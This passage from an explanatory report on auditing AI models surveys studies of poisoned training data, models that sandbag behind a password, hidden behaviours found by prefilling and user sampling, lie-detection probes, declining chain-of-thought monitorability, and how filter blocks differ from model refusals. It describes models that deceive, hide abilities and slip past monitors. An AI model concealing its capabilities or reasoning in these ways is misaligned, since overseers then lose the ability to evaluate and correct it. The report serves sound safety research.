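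Inspecting the training data worked better. The researchers mixed the planted conversations into ordinary ones, drew 100 at random and had another language model rate how concerning each was from 1 to 5. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. When a sixteenth was poisoned, it was three of five, and when a thirty-second was, it was one of three. Finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation, and no query had produced anything comparable at the first three levels.

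These are small counts, and the method would work less well if poisoned data were rarer. In each sample, about two harmless conversations, or roughly 2%, also got the top rating. Lamerton and Roger cite work in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. If a million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, and the monitor caught 40% of them with the same false-alarm rate, it would flag about 100 poisoned documents and 20,000 harmless ones. A flagged document would still have about a 1 in 200 chance of being poisoned, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a document picked at random. The planted conversations also encouraged political violence, which is obviously alarming. A loyalty that only subtly biased policy advice would involve less conspicuous training data, and Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to craft data that evades such monitoring entirely.

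Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods, so their results show how much access to training data helps compared with queries alone, but not what access to the weights would have added.

### Five models, two of them holding back

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do, for example by failing a test of dangerous abilities on purpose. The blue team received five models, with access to their weights from the start, and had to say which were sandbagging and on which tests.

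Two of the models underperformed by design. "Cedar", a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, imitated a much smaller Llama on most tasks unless a password appeared in the prompt. "Oak" underperformed only on hacking challenges that involved tools. Of the three harmless models, two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. The third was a small, trusted model that the red team had padded with layers that do nothing.

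In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It relied mainly on black-box methods, reading transcripts and trying different prompts. It judged one of the five models correctly. It rightly suspected Oak, but it also suspected all three harmless models, and it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other harmful model.

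Cedar went undetected because it made the kind of mistakes a weaker model makes. One test question asked for the number of musical instruments in a list. Cedar answered 11, which is correct, with the password and 8 without it. The small Llama model it imitated answered 6. Cedar's wrong answer does not look deliberate. As with the two study apps, a strong model that imitates a weak one gives much the same replies as a weak one. Prompting did not distinguish Cedar from harmless models either, because some of them improved more than Cedar did, sometimes with prompts as irrelevant as Bible verses.

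Black-box methods had done better in an earlier trial with simpler models, where the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and raised no false alarms. Those sandbaggers had learned from a model told to underperform, and they sometimes made obviously intentional errors.

Access to the weights helped in two ways. In the first phase, the team trained linear probes to recognise deception in the activations. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores across many tests, but they also reacted to double negatives, so the team did not trust them enough to act on them. In the second phase, the team could fine-tune the models, and training Cedar on a single correct answer from a test sharply raised its test scores. The team then identified Cedar with confidence.

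Even so, the final score was two out of five. A team that called every model harmless would have scored three. The team cleared one harmless model but dropped its correct suspicion of Oak because it ran out of time to train it on the hacking challenges. Later analysis showed that this training would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning also raised one harmless model's score on a science test by 10 points, so improvement after fine-tuning does not prove that a model was sandbagging. The method is better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it, which may be enough for an evaluator who mainly wants to know what a model can do.

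### Where black-box tools came out ahead

Auditing games with human players are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the answer. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the blue team with an AI agent. They made 56 versions of a Llama model by training in each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. One model favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. One correct guess counted as success, which is a lenient standard.

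Three black-box tools did best. In text completion, the model continues raw text with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of its own. In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and the model continues it. All three are based on the idea that training taught the model to keep its secret when it answers as an assistant, so it may be more likely to reveal it in other contexts.

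| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with the helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

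User sampling, for example, makes the model write user messages. The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this bias.

White-box tools helped on some models. The agent found a model's selective scepticism about AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But prefilling and text completion with the helper each led to 15 successes. Across the models with the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools lowered the success rate by about four percentage points.

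This result reflects how well one agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, used the tools, not how much information the weights contain. The agent often used them badly. It never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead. A more capable agent might learn more from the same activations.

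The black-box advantage also depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. It was largest for models trained on documents describing the behaviour, where text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time. This may be partly because text completion gets the model to produce similar documents. For models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

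Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar ranking of methods in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. In two of the three settings, where the secret was a coded instruction or the user's gender, prefilling and user sampling let an auditor model guess the secret over 90% of the time, more often than white-box tools did. In the third setting, where the secret was a word, no method worked well. The auditors knew what kind of secret to look for, and random guessing would have been right half the time for gender.

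These black-box successes are of limited use to an ordinary outsider. Cywiński and colleagues count any method that only feeds in text and samples more text as black-box, including ones that a standard API does not offer. For example, the pharmacology student cannot make the study app write the student's own next message. The games also used models without the classifiers that might block a revealing prompt or its answer in a deployed system. Ordinary chat, which scored 35.5% in AuditBench, is closer to what an outsider can do.

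### Are planted flaws a fair test?

Planted flaws may be too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found marks of the training in their activations. A researcher can often expose the flaw by amplifying the average difference in activations between the original and the trained model. If natural flaws leave no such marks, these experiments make white-box tools look better than they are. Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an earlier draft, where white-box tools did unrealistically well at finding the secret word. The tools' advantage shrank once the researchers mixed unrelated chats into the training data.

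Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to train harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into 61 small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of white-box tools still varied widely with the method. Quirks were often harder to identify with these tools when the researchers worked them into the model's normal post-training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. Quirks that one model had picked up from another model's outputs were generally much harder still.

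There is also evidence that planted flaws can be too hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that the training used to plant them often damages a model in other ways. Some released models repeat themselves in ordinary conversation, and some answer only yes or no, which leaves an auditor little to question. When the researchers retrained 80 of these models more gently, those that regained the most general ability also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens, a tool that translates intermediate activations into words. This is a correlation, so something other than the damage may have hidden the flaws.

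A planted flaw may also differ in kind from real deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that models trained to underperform without a password probably show something closer to a reflex. Taylor and colleagues accept that this may be true of Cedar. A model that had to decide for itself when to underperform might reveal its plan in its chain of thought, which would make it easier to catch, but it might also adapt to the auditor, which Cedar could not do.

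These objections weaken the evidence from successful audits more than the evidence from failed ones. A 90% success rate on secrets planted by one method is weak evidence that auditors would find secrets that arise another way. But Cedar hid most of its ability through weeks of transcript reading and prompting, so anyone who claims that such an audit rules out sandbagging has to explain why the next model could not do the same. A dishonest developer could also build such a model on purpose, which makes planted flaws a real risk.

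Another reply is to use flaws that researchers did not plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid politically sensitive subjects. The models often gave false answers about the Tiananmen protests or the treatment of Uyghurs but occasionally gave true ones, so they had the information. Another language model generated 960 questions on such subjects. The researchers kept the 100 that one of the Chinese models answered least accurately, used 90 of them for the final tests, and checked the answers against facts from an uncensored model.

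Several black-box methods from the planted games also worked here. The models gave more true answers when they continued plain text without the chat format, or when the prompt began with examples of honest answers to other questions. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty also helped, though it requires more than query access. Asking a model whether its own answer was false worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model, and linear probes did about as well with less computation. No method eliminated all the false answers. The researchers had a large advantage over most auditors because they knew which subjects the models lied about and had the true answers for comparison.

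## Experiments that vary what the auditor can see

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho run the same audit many times, changing either the auditor's access to the model's internals, the amount of data, or the auditor's computing power. Marks and colleagues' auditing game did not vary these resources one at a time.

The researchers train a probe, here a small neural network, to stand in for the auditor and answer the audit's question. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's outputs. The next level adds the numbers behind each output, such as the probabilities of the words in a reply. Further levels add activations from the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer closest to the output and working back towards the input. The auditor's data is measured by the number of queries or transcripts, and its computing power by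 the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

The researchers trained the probe 64 times at each combination of the three resources, with different random choices each time, and scored it on cases it had not trained on. If two combinations get the same score, an auditor can swap one for the other. Suppose 1,000 queries without activations worked as well as 100 queries with them. A company that wanted to keep its activations private could offer the auditor 900 more queries instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho call the rate of this trade an exchange rate.

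The probe has a large advantage over a real auditor because it learns from examples whose correct answers the researchers already know. But a better method might extract more information from the same access, so each score is only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve. The experiments also don't test full white-box access, since the probe never receives weights, gradients or training data. Every access level above the lowest is therefore grey-box by Casper and colleagues' definitions.

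### The gap between two groups

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another, the gap is 0.20. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small classifiers, rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it, to produce gaps of many sizes. They trained the probe on 1,155 of these classifiers and then used it to estimate the gaps of 253 others, with 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

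For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Revealing the classifier's raw score and all its hidden layers cut the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the yes-or-no predictions alone were enough for a fairly accurate estimate.

This makes sense because a fairness gap is a property of the outputs. The auditor's main problem is that a small sample of applicants may be unrepresentative. In the lender example, an auditor who sends *m* applicants from each group and subtracts one approval rate from the other gets an estimate with a standard error of

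√(0.6 × 0.4 / m + 0.4 × 0.6 / m)

This is about 0.49 with two applicants per group (more than twice the gap itself), 0.10 with 50, and 0.01 with 5,000. Looking at hidden layers does little to correct a sample that is unrepresentative by chance.

Larger probes also cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, but this probably has more to do with the probe's design than with auditing in general. In the main results, the probe had to compute the gap between groups from the queries and the distances between every pair of query-and-response points, up to 5,450 numbers in total, without being given each group's average prediction. An auditor can subtract one average from the other, which takes very little computation.

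O'Neil had questions of this kind in mind when she defended black-box audits, and the result supports her. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model treats two groups differently should ask for more of the model's decisions before asking for its activations.

### An answer to a different query

A dishonest developer could answer an auditor's query about one applicant with the model's response to a different applicant. To test whether a probe could detect this, Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,500 more classifiers and produced one honest and one falsified response to each query. They took each falsified response from a similar input on which the classifier had reached the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

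They scored the probe by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen falsified response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed near 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. "Approved" is a possible answer for any applicant, so to detect a false one the probe would have to predict what this classifier outputs for that applicant, which in effect means learning the classifier itself.

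Access to the internals helped, though not every layer was useful. Averaged over all amounts of data and probe sizes, the raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer added 0.05. Goyal, Cen and Ho think the first layer may preserve information about the input that later layers have lost. If so, the probe can detect when those activations don't match the query the auditor sent.

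Even with these gains, the average is only about 0.69, partly because it includes probes that were trained on a single query per classifier and did little better than chance. More queries helped, up to about 100 per classifier, but larger probes rarely made much difference.

The value of access also depends on how careful the dishonest developer is. In an earlier version, the researchers took the falsified responses from the nearest input with the opposite decision, without matching the confidence. Those inputs tended to be borderline cases, so the raw score alone was enough to detect the falsified responses almost perfectly. A company might disclose this single number per response far more readily than its hidden layers, and an auditor facing a careless developer would not need further access.

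An auditor with the weights would not need a probe, because they could run the query themselves and compare their result with the reported one, provided the developer had given them the weights it actually uses.

### Lies in four language models

The remaining task is closer to the audits in the previous section because it involves language models with up to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to classify each model reply as a lie or not. Goyal, Cen and Ho took the replies from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies from open models. In the part they used for training, a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. One model told to deceive replied that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish. The dataset counts a wrong answer as a lie only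 if the model judges the same statement correctly under neutral prompts.

The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The researchers trained it on between 100 and 3,000 labelled transcripts per model. The table shows its average AUROC, with the largest probe size, on statements it had not trained on. "One layer" means the reply text, the word probabilities and the hidden layer closest to the output.

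| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and probabilities | 100 transcripts, one layer | 3,000 transcripts, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

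On average, having 30 times as many transcripts did not quite make up for the missing layer. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and the word probabilities scored 0.90, compared with 0.92 for 100 transcripts and one layer. Strictly black-box access, with the text alone, gave 0.86. Having 3,000 transcripts and one layer together gave 0.98, and deeper layers then added very little. Computing power hardly mattered, since with 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 at any level of access.

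But this average covers large differences between the models. On Qwen, no amount of data tested came close to making up for the loss of access to the hidden layer. On Gemma the two combinations did equally well, and on Mistral the one with the larger dataset did better. A regulator who relied on Gemma to decide how much extra data makes up for missing activations would badly underestimate what an auditor of Qwen loses without them.

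The comparison may also be unfair to black-box auditors. The probe received the text as word counts compressed into 129 numbers, so it lost the word order, and it had no geographical facts to check the replies against. A person with an encyclopedia would have caught nearly every lie in this set from the reply alone, because the lies were all wrong answers to easy factual questions. The 0.86 measures how well lies can be spotted from their wording, which is much harder than checking the facts.

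The comparison may also have unfairly favoured the activations, because the researchers included the system prompt when they ran the transcripts through the models again to collect activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho acknowledge that the probe may have learned, at least in part, to recognise the instruction to deceive rather than the lying itself. Evidence of such an instruction would be valuable to an auditor of a deployed system, but it would not help catch a model that lies without being told to.

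This may also explain why access to internals looks so much more useful here than in AuditBench, where black-box tools beat white-box ones. The probe had labelled examples of what it was meant to detect, while Sheshadri and colleagues' agent had to interpret its tools' output without being told what was wrong with the model.

### Lies of a new kind

Goyal, Cen and Ho then tested the same probes, without further training, on lies from three other settings. In the first, a user announces a harmful plan and asks whether the model knows the answer to a dangerous question, and the model falsely says that it does not. In the second, the user asks for the answer, and the model picks a different option from the one it picks under neutral conditions. In the third, the model claims a character trait that contradicts how it normally describes itself.

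With 3,000 transcripts and all the layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie. On the new kinds they averaged 0.67, which means they rated a lie as more suspicious than an honest reply only about two times in three. The table gives the AUROC with the text alone, then with full access. The dataset does not cover every combination.

| New kind of lie | Mistral | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
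|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies knowing the answer | 0.41 → 0.68 | – | 0.54 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.87 |
| Picks a different option | 0.46 → 0.47 | – | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.74 |
| Misdescribes itself | – | 0.65 → 0.79 | 0.73 → 0.81 | – |

Full access was never worse than text alone, but it was sometimes worse than partial access. When Llama picked a different option, the probe scored 0.57 with the text and word probabilities, but 0.49 when it also had the hidden layers. On Mistral, the score fell from 0.56 to 0.47. Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that the hidden layers contain many details specific to the lies used in training, which the probe may have learned, while the eight numbers summarising the probabilities describe replies more generally.

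More data could make results worse for the same reason. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on new lies by 0.015 to 0.028 at every level that included hidden layers, but raised it slightly at the levels without them.

An auditor of a commercial model would usually be in this position. The auditor can train a probe on lies that someone has already identified, but needs it to detect lies that nobody has identified yet. Scores of 0.98 or 0.99 are therefore a poor guide to what an auditor would achieve in practice with the same access. The fairness result applies more readily to real audits, because the auditor can define the gap in advance and does not need examples of a hidden flaw.

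Goyal, Cen and Ho conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together, and for a particular purpose. Their results support this, although they tested only three purposes and did not let the auditor choose new queries in response to earlier answers.

### Reading the reasoning as well as the answer

A provider could also give an auditor the chain of thought, which reveals more than the answer does but requires no activations. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) sets out when this can help. A monitor is a program that tries to predict some attribute of a model's behaviour, such as whether its code cheats on a test. If α_CoT is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, and α_Prompt is the accuracy of the best one that reads only the prompt, the gain from the reasoning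 is

δ = α_CoT − α_Prompt

Suppose a model cheats on 30% of a set of coding tasks whose prompts look alike. The best prompt-only monitor always predicts "honest" and is right 70% of the time. If the cheating is explicit in the reasoning in two thirds of the cheating cases, and the reasoning never mentions cheating in the honest ones, the best monitor with access to the reasoning is right 90% of the time, so δ is 20 percentage points.

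The gain can be above zero only if someone who knows the prompt can learn more about the output by reading the reasoning. The paper expresses this condition as I(Z; O | X) > 0, where I is the conditional mutual information, X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output.

An outsider can usually see the output already, so the value of seeing the reasoning depends on what it adds. If the pharmacology student's study app gave out a recipe for a toxin, the recipe would be in the reply, and an auditor wouldn't need the reasoning to find it. But if the model declined to answer because of a phrase in the student's lecture notes, the reasoning might mention the notes when the reply didn't.

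OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares monitors with different views of the same models. It uses 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In some evaluations, OpenAI changes one thing, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to determine whether the change affected the answer. In others, experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. The rest concern properties that OpenAI can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

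The score, g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and wrongly flags 10% of honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the model's chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. OpenAI also varied how long the monitor could reason before giving its verdict. Verdicts improved faster with longer reasoning when the monitor could read the chain of thought. In the lie-detection experiment, by contrast, extra computing power helped little at any level of access.

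In the study, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. These questions helped the monitor, but they helped less when it could read only the model's new answer and not the reasoning behind it. A chatbot user who tries to make up for missing access by asking such questions sees only the answer, or at most a summary of the reasoning.

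*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measures the gap between reasoning and answers in open-weight models, whose full reasoning anyone can read. The researchers gave the models misleading hints and checked whether the reasoning or the answer acknowledged their influence. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The figure was over 90% for Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, though some of Step-3.5-Flash's answers had been cut short. The answer mentioned a hint that the reasoning left out in only 0.5% of cases.

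The reasoning was also incomplete. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged it. OpenAI likewise found that its own models' reasoning gave monitors very little useful information in one test of sycophancy. Each of OpenAI's evaluations covers only one aspect of behaviour, and results from artificial tests may not apply to real use, particularly if a model recognises that it is being tested.

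### Less to read in GPT-6 Astra

Access to a model's reasoning is useful only while the model writes down what a monitor needs. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, had not noticeably reduced monitorability. It had studied two training runs, and warned that much larger ones might give different results. Nine months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had found Astra less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

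For the comparison, OpenAI used the evaluations from its earlier study, along with some newer ones, and gave the monitor three different views.

| What the monitor sees, besides the input | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrows when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

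According to OpenAI, most of the decline in the first row came from shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Some chains of thought were empty or nearly so. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, but a difference remained in two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions in which the patient offers an opinion. In both, the added information shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning supported each answer on grounds that appeared unrelated to that information.

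Part of the improvement in the second row is a real gain for outsiders, who never see the reasoning. In two of the tests, Astra acknowledged more often in its final answers that it had used the information OpenAI had added. But OpenAI does not regard the higher scores in two other tests as meaningful, because they came from the monitor misjudging GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with Astra, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions and outputs.

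OpenAI also found that Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models when it was not allowed to reason in writing first. On such tasks, a developer's monitor can see only actions and outputs. These may be enough to catch highly destructive actions, which OpenAI thinks would usually look suspicious by themselves, but the monitor cannot use them to distinguish deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. Taylor and colleagues' blue team failed to make this distinction when it judged Cedar from its replies.

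OpenAI also says that its concerns rest largely on adversarial tests, in which it instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. However, the decline in the table appeared in tests without that instruction. A model can behave better and still be harder to monitor, but Astra's lower rate of violations is less reassuring if part of the evidence for it comes from reading chains of thought. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, and it is investigating monitors that read activations.

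Future model designs could make this more urgent. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing the next piece of text, so it can do more computation without producing more text. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

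*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) offers early evidence from smaller models. Monitors that saw only actions did much worse than those that read the reasoning, and on some tasks their performance fell more as the number of loops increased. In several examples from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, more loops led to shorter final answers that no longer explained how a cue in the prompt had affected them, even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation. The reasoning still made the connection explicit, so an auditor who saw only the answers would have missed it. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations and do not claim that they are typical or that the model was hiding anything.

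## Separating the moderation layer's refusals from the model's

When a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, even an auditor who can read the model's whole chain of thought will find nothing there about that request. To find out how much of a system's caution comes from the model, the auditor has to separate the model's refusals from the filter's. Whoever runs the filter can do this easily, but it is hard for anyone else.

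### Three ways to refuse 90%

Suppose a filter blocks a share g of all requests, and the model refuses a share m of the rest. The refusal rate that users observe is

g + (1 − g)m

Three very different systems can refuse 90% of the same harmful requests:

| Filter blocks (g) | Model refuses, of the rest (m) | Observed refusals | Refusals if the filter fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 90% | 0% |
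| 0 | 0.9 | 0 + 1 × 0.9 = 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% | 80% |

A system that relies only on its filter or only on its model to refuse harmful requests behaves like one of the two study apps described earlier. If the filter failed or the company removed it, the mixed system would answer 20% of harmful requests instead of 10%.

The last column assumes that the model would refuse the blocked requests as often as it refuses the ones it receives, which need not be true. Let b be the share of blocked requests that the model would have refused by itself. Without the filter, the refusal rate is

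gb + (1 − g)m

so the filter adds g(1 − b). If g is 0.9 and m is 0, the rate without the filter could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, depending on b. At b = 1, the filter blocks only what the model would have refused anyway, and switching it off changes nothing. An auditor therefore needs more than a count of who refused what. Someone also has to send the blocked requests to the model with the filter off, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra without system-level safeguards.

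### 28 blocks and 34 refusals

Whoever runs a moderation filter can count its blocks separately from the model's refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) does this using the fact that a typical filter returns a fixed refusal message and never passes the request to the model. Every reply that exactly matches this message is therefore a block, not a refusal by the model. The match must be exact because a search for similar wording would also catch the model's own refusals. Another language model then identifies the refusals among the remaining replies. Evaluators can apply the method to saved replies, so it requires no new queries.

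In one test, the researchers put WildGuard, a text filter, in front of a small open model and sent 100 disguised harmful requests. The filter blocked 28, and the model refused 34 of the other 72. In the formula, g is 0.28, m is about 0.47 (34/72), and the observed refusal rate is 62%. The filter accounted for 28 of the 62 refusals, or 45%. That share ranged from 41% to 45% across two models and two kinds of disguise.

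This share depended heavily on what the filter received. When the researchers gave it the plain request behind each disguise, it blocked 98 of 100, leaving the model almost nothing to refuse, and the filter's share rose to 99%. A deployed filter never receives the plain request, but test code that mixes up the two versions can supply it without the evaluator noticing. When none of the harmful content reached the filter, its share was 0%, although one model still refused 91 of 100 requests. Zhang and colleagues point out that all three situations would look the same in an ordinary results table.

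They also warn that the filter's share of refusals does not measure how much harm it prevents. In the test where the filter blocked 28 requests, the model gave harmful answers to 57 of the 100 requests without the filter and to 48 with it, so the blocks removed about nine harmful answers. Most of the other blocked requests would have led to a refusal or a harmless reply. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, 28 to 30 blocks reduced harmful answers by 9 to 20, and the reduction was statistically significant in three of the four. Conversely, a system whose filter contributes nothing can still be safe if its model refuses.

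### A filter in front of a permissive model

In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) saved an unfiltered reply from a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to each of 970 test prompts. They then scored the prompts with Jev, a model that returns a probability instead of text, and worked out which replies a filter would have stopped. The saved replies show what the model would have done with every blocked prompt.

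Of the 720 prompts labelled harmful, the model alone answered 527. With a filter that blocked everything Jev scored at 0.5 or higher, it answered 17. The filter blocked 698 prompts, and the model refused five of the remaining 22. Judging by the saved replies, the model would have refused 188 of the blocked prompts anyway, so b is 27% and the other 510 blocks changed the outcome. Most of this system's refusals therefore depend on the filter, and if it failed, almost three quarters of the harmful prompts would get an answer.

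The filter also blocked legitimate questions. The test set included 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to choke an opponent in judo. With the filter added, refusals of these prompts rose from 3 to 27. The filter caused 24 of them, and the model had answered all 24 prompts when tested alone. A developer who responded to complaints about these refusals by retraining the model to be less cautious would have fixed almost none of them. One of the model's own three refusals was a counting error. The model had answered a question about pineapples joining political parties, but the automatic detector misclassified the answer as a refusal because of a phrase in it.

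In a variant of the filter, most refusals of safe prompts came from a check on the model's answers instead. The variant blocked prompts outright only at scores of 0.9 or higher and let those below 0.3 through. For scores in between, Jev read the model's answer before deciding. The system refused only ten safe prompts: one at the input check, three by the model and six at the answer check. But it also answered 40 harmful prompts, up from 17. An outsider testing this design would have to distinguish three sources of refusals, one of which acts only after the model has complied with the prompt.

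In these figures, a reply counts as "answered" if nothing blocked it and it contained none of 14 typical refusal phrases. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts and found that six were harmless. The small model also refuses so rarely that the filter probably contributes much more here than it would in front of a leading commercial model.

### Catching what the model would refuse anyway

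A more cautious model leaves fewer harmful requests for the filter to catch, and the filter may be worst at catching the ones that remain. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested this with 647 harmful requests, each written in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Human annotators and language models checked that the intent stayed the same across versions. Karne sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

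Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were language models that read the request, and three used the target model's activations. To make them comparable, Karne set each one to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. All seven flagged more requests as the wording became blunter, so they flagged the fewest where the model answered most often. With indirect wording, they flagged refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones.

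Karne's percentages for the four text-reading monitors give roughly these numbers of blocks among the 647 indirect requests:

| Monitor | Blocked, but the model would have refused anyway | Blocked, and the model would have answered | Share of blocks that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 80 | 14 | 15% |
| Qwen3Guard | 169 | 88 | 34% |
| WildGuard | 193 | 160 | 45% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 193 | 187 | 49% |

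Llama Guard 3, placed in front of the model, would produce about 29% of the system's refusals but raise the refusal rate only from 47% to 50%. Results on the blunt versions of the requests are even more misleading. Qwen3Guard flagged 99% of them, about 640 requests, but the model would have answered only 12, and the filter caught nine of those. A benchmark of blunt requests would therefore give this filter a near-perfect score even though it added almost no refusals to the model's own.

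The overlap also means that several layers of defence protect less than is usually argued. About 39% of the indirect requests got past both Qwen3Guard and the model, compared with about 32% if the two had failed independently. Adding a second monitor hardly helped when the pair had to stay within the same 1% false-alarm limit. No pair that blocked a request whenever either monitor flagged it did better than the best single monitor.

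Karne traces the overlap to a shared shortcut, in which the model and the monitors both treat openly stated harm as a sign that a request is harmful. Shifting Qwen3Guard's activations along the direction that separates blunt from indirect wording, without changing the text, raised its detection rate from 26% to 100% on the indirect requests the model answers. Training can weaken the shortcut. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests at all three levels of bluntness, it caught 89% of held-out requests that the model would answer, up from 24%.

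The model refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer one, and two separate graders both found a harmful answer for 86% of these requests. The results come mainly from one model, though Karne found the same pattern with Qwen3-32B.

### Errors, stock phrases and ordinary sentences

An outsider does not know the filter's message, so they cannot count exact matches. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, look for signs of a filter in the replies themselves. They analysed 156,486 replies from 14 language models, which had been asked in up to six languages to describe 2,371 political figures. About 3.3% of the replies were refusals, which the researchers divided into three types:

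- An error refusal is a moderation error from the API in place of a reply.
- A canned refusal is a refusal whose exact text appears in at least a set number of replies.
- A generated refusal is any other refusal. A separate language model identifies these by comparing the reply with a Wikipedia text about the person.

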